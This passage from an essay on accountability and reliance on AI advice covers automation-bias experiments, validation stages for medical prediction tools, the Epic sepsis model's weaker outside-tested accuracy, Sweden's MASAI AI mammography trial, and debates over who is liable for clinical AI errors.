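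*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial, due to run until late 2027, that may help separate these effects. About 400 people will use an AI tool to forecast demand for products. Some will be responsible for the tool's errors, and for others, an outside team will be responsible. A second experiment of the same size will vary who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's outputs. In this trial, "liability" will mean blame in an online task, not a legal penalty.

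### Outputs that people cannot evaluate

Most of these experiments were short simulations with students or online workers. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75 percent of the submissions they received because people failed attention checks, got distracted or used AI to answer questions. Participants in the AI studies spent minutes on tasks that meant little to them, whereas a biologist may have years of work and a reputation at stake. Wilkins also notes in a thesis that it is unclear whether the older findings on accountability apply to today's automation.

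In two of the AI studies, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate from a real tool. Someone who sees one error in 50 has much less reason to stay alert. The students in Skitka's baseline experiment used a more realistic aid that was right about 94 percent of the time, and they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Participants in these experiments usually had some way to detect the errors. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and Matschak and colleagues altered the data on the cars to create mistakes clear enough for people to identify. When accountability worked, it got people to use information they already had or could easily get. Even expertise may not be enough to catch AI errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite evidence that wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of radiologists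 at every level of experience.

The experiment in which workers judged hotel reviews is probably the best guide to what happens when people can't evaluate an output. The workers could hardly tell a genuine review from a fake one. When they could lose money, they changed their answers in 16 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent on fixed pay, but they were no more accurate.

The model by Holstein and colleagues predicts much the same for the biologist. Suppose that, without a laboratory test, she could name the right enzyme 20 percent of the time and the AI could 80 percent. She does better to accept its answer than to choose one herself, however much she has to lose. Reminders like those Liu and Wu used wouldn't help her either if she has no opinion of her own, because she would never disagree with the AI.

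But the biologist has options that these participants lacked. She can disable the gene and see whether the bacterium grows, or she can decline to publish. If accountability improves claims like hers, it probably does so by making her do one of these things. Researchers could study this by letting some participants pay for an accurate test or decline to answer, then comparing those who are held accountable with those who are not.

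## Medicine: validating tools whose workings are unknown

Doctors answer for their work more directly than most people, because patients can sue them and licensing boards can stop them practising. Yet they have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing for certain why it steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors may also rely on opaque AI, provided good tests show it works.

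### Trials before theories

Critics of opaque AI often expect a medical system to justify its advice by citing causes, as an expert would. London thinks this standard suits fields such as structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know much less about the causes they deal with, and their explanations have often been false. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people got lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

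Even if a surgeon had clearly explained the larger operation to a patient and sincerely taken responsibility for it, the patient would still have been better off with the trial results.

London also discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as safer than average, which matched the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The developers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network predicted deaths under normal care, and nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. London wants regulators to limit AI systems to the tasks they have been tested for, just as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Still,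 a readable model may reveal this kind of mismatch before anybody gets hurt.

The comparison with drugs has the same weakness as the one with thermometers. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a prediction model depends on which tests the staff order and how they record them, and both vary between hospitals.

London considers it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models over more accurate ones without evidence of some compensating benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors are right about 85 percent of cases on their own, 95 percent with an opaque system and 92 percent with an interpretable one. If half of them would use the opaque system and nine in ten the interpretable one, average accuracy would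 be 90 percent with the opaque system and about 91 percent with the interpretable one. But this reason to choose the interpretable system lasts only as long as doctors prefer it, and good trial results might change their minds.

### Believing a diagnosis and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. If an AI system reliably calculates the right dose of chemotherapy, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation. They doubt that a second algorithm can remove the opacity by explaining the first, for example by mapping the parts of a scan that most affected its output. The second algorithm is opaque too, so the doctor needs a reason to believe its explanation.

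But reliability justifies only believing an algorithm's output, not acting on it. If an algorithm reliably detected that a premature baby had an increased risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so Durán and Jongsma conclude that someone still has to weigh the risks, preferably together with the patient or family.

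Critics worry that opaque AI will take such choices away from patients. A system that ranks treatments by survival time may not suit a patient who cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is offering only one option, which a transparent system could also do. An opaque system could list several treatments, and the doctor could explain the risks of each. This reply is less complete for a diagnosis, since a woman who hears that she may have cancer may want to know why. Her doctor could say that 30 of every 100 women with her result turn out to have it. That is a good reason to believe her risk is high, but it doesn't explain what the system detected.

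Another objection is that doctors can't be responsible for the mistakes of a system they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them could fully explain. Koskinen would reply that somebody else can explain a scanner. That matters if the doctor's responsibility is supposed to make the diagnosis credible, but in this account the diagnosis is credible because the system is reliable. The doctor is responsible only for her decision to use the system and for what she does with the result.

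Hidden bias is harder to deal with. A reliabilist can ask for separate results for each group of patients, which can reveal differences between them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups. But it raised a false alarm for about 32 percent of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, compared with less than 1 percent of those under 34.

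Testing by group can fail if the records are biased. Researchers commonly count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, those cases are not recorded as sepsis, and a tool that overlooks them too will look accurate.

### Four stages of testing

Developers usually start with a *retrospective* test, in which they run a tool on old records with known outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes one by Moshina and colleagues, who ran a commercial AI system on 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. If the AI had read every scan first and sent only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, radiologists would have read about 70 percent fewer scans and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Tests like this are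 cheap and can cover many patients, but they can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI had flagged every scan they saw.

The next stage is *external validation*, which means testing the tool at other hospitals. A tool can be less useful there even if it works as well as before, as the network trained on ID photos would be in a town with few criminals. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 90 percent and 1,000 people take the test in each of two places.

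| | Hospital ward (20% are ill) | Screening clinic (1% are ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people the test flags | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy people the test flags | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 8% |

If *p* is the share of people who are ill, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

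A developer who tested the tool on the ward could honestly report that 69 percent of its positive results were right. A doctor in the clinic who relied on this figure would be wrong about most of the people she treated, yet she would be just as accountable as her colleague on the ward. Negative results are a little more reliable in the clinic, at 99.9 percent compared with 97 percent. Another hospital may also have older patients or different equipment, which can change the sensitivity and specificity themselves.

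External validation shows how accurate a tool is, but patients benefit only if somebody does something useful with the result. A *randomised trial* assigns patients by chance to care with or without the tool. If the groups are large, a difference in their health is probably due to the tool and the way the staff used it. Trials take years, though, and the developer may have replaced the tool by the end. They also provide little evidence about countries with different patients or about unmeasured outcomes.

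The last stage, *monitoring* after release, can detect changes in the patients, the equipment or the software. But acting on a tool's warnings can hide whether they were right, as it does with COMPAS scores. If a tool correctly warns about 100 patients and early antibiotics stop 60 of them from developing sepsis, the records will show 60 false alarms. Acting on a warning can also help make a false alarm look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that an alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis.

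One solution is to run a tool silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone, as Tuttle and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues would have liked to do this, but their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record systems to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, but Epic kept it private, so doctors couldn't inspect it. They were still accountable for their patients, and the government judged their hospitals partly on their sepsis care. That pressure may have encouraged hospitals to adopt the tool.

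In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUC, the chance that it would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing would get 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and Singh's team found 63 percent. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were right. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, and identified only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

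In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Singh's team used a different definition and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

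Doctors could easily have overlooked this weakness, because they saw the model's false alarms but got no alert for the patients it missed. It took a review of thousands of patients' records to show that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 82 and 92 percent, roughly in line with Epic's own figures. It was more accurate than the first version at every site, though it is harder to follow than the old formula. But only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it saved lives.

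The results also varied between sites. At the University of Michigan, 13 percent of the model's warnings were right, compared with 20 percent at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. Sepsis was more common in Michigan, affecting about 4.1 percent of the patients in the analysis compared with 1.8 percent at MetroHealth, so a model equally accurate at both would have been right more often in Michigan. But its specificity was only 83 percent there, compared with 96 percent at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients tended to be more seriously ill, and it's hard to pick out the patients with sepsis when many others look nearly as sick. The score at which the model caught 60 percent of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

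The same tool can produce very different figures on the same patients, depending on how its predictions are assessed. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they took each patient's highest score, as most researchers do, the AUC was 86 percent and 14.5 percent of alerts were right. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how doctors see them, the AUC fell to 62 percent and only 4 percent of alerts were right. A hospital that asks for the AUC but not how it was calculated could easily be misled.

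In August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review in which Northwell Health researchers found an average AUC of 65 percent for the sepsis model across outside tests. Epic replied that most of those tests covered its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate the tools locally.

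### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers tested an AI system for breast screening much more thoroughly before recommending it. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported reading. In AI-supported reading, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

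The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

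| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. Several news reports said that AI cut interval cancers by 12 percent, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly passed that test.

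The gain in sensitivity is better established. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which fits the 29 percent increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Finding the remaining 65 or so early may help many of these women, but some of those cancers might never have harmed them. Longer follow-up could show how many would have been harmless and whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

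Radiologists were accountable for the readings in both groups, so accountability can't explain the difference between them. Most women in the AI group had one accountable reader instead of two, and radiologists did 44 percent less reading. At least by this trial's measures, a well-tested tool replaced the second radiologist for most women without making the results worse. The trial does not show how the AI would perform without a radiologist.

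Several Swedish regions have already introduced the method. England is running its own trial, which is sensible because its screening programme and patients differ from Sweden's. The trial will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4 that recruitment had begun.

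### What the clinician's signature adds

A clinician's signature adds little to the evidence that a well-tested tool works. But the clinician knows who the patient is, which the testers did not. Suppose she is looking after a feverish 25-year-old, and the sepsis tool has raised no alert. In the test by Tuttle and colleagues, the tool caught 62 percent of all sepsis cases but only 35 percent of those in patients under 34. The second figure is rough because it comes from just 54 cases, but she still should not let the lack of an alert outweigh her own suspicion.

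A doctor can also overrule the tool when she has information it lacks, but this doesn't always improve the results. Suppose a tool is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and she overrules it 50 times. If the tool was wrong in 35 of those cases, the total rises to 970. If it was wrong in only 20, the total falls to 940. Overruling the tool improves the results only if she is right more than half the time she does it, which a hospital can check by recording the outcomes. Making her feel responsible may not be enough, since the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment were no more accurate when they bore full responsibility.

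A clinician is well placed to notice glaring failures, such as a report that describes the wrong patient, but not gradual ones. If a doctor sees five cases of sepsis a month and a tool's sensitivity falls from 60 to 40 percent, she can expect it to miss three of them instead of two, which she would hardly notice. In a hospital with 200 cases a month, missed cases would rise from about 80 to about 120. A clinician's reports are therefore most useful if somebody collects them.

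The patient may also want someone who will answer to her. If a tool misses a cancer, she can ask her doctor why nobody ordered another test.

But having someone to trust doesn't make up for a lack of competence. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. She appeared to take responsibility for her patients' care, and they probably trusted her, but they needed somebody to check her degree.

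### Who is liable

In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81 percent of physicians said they used AI professionally, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). An executive at a large malpractice insurer, quoted in Physicians Practice (2026), says that American law doesn't clearly divide liability between doctors, hospitals and developers, and that physicians bear the main risk because they "sign the record and make the clinical decision". In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended holding clinicians liable for AI's medical errors, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025).

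These rules don't necessarily encourage doctors to use AI well. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an argument that doctors are safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because the law protects them if they follow the usual standard of care. If a well-tested tool recommends a better but unusual dose, a doctor takes a legal risk by following it. But ignoring the tool may be risky too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

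Doctors' representatives want to change this. In August 2026 the AMA advanced a framework for AI liability, and in November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). A recent AMA brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

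The AMA has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members. But its main principle, that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, fits the history of the Epic model. A doctor on the ward could not have discovered its weakness one patient at a time. The hospitals had the records needed to test it, and if they or Epic had been liable for what it missed, they would have had a strong reason to do so before switching it on.
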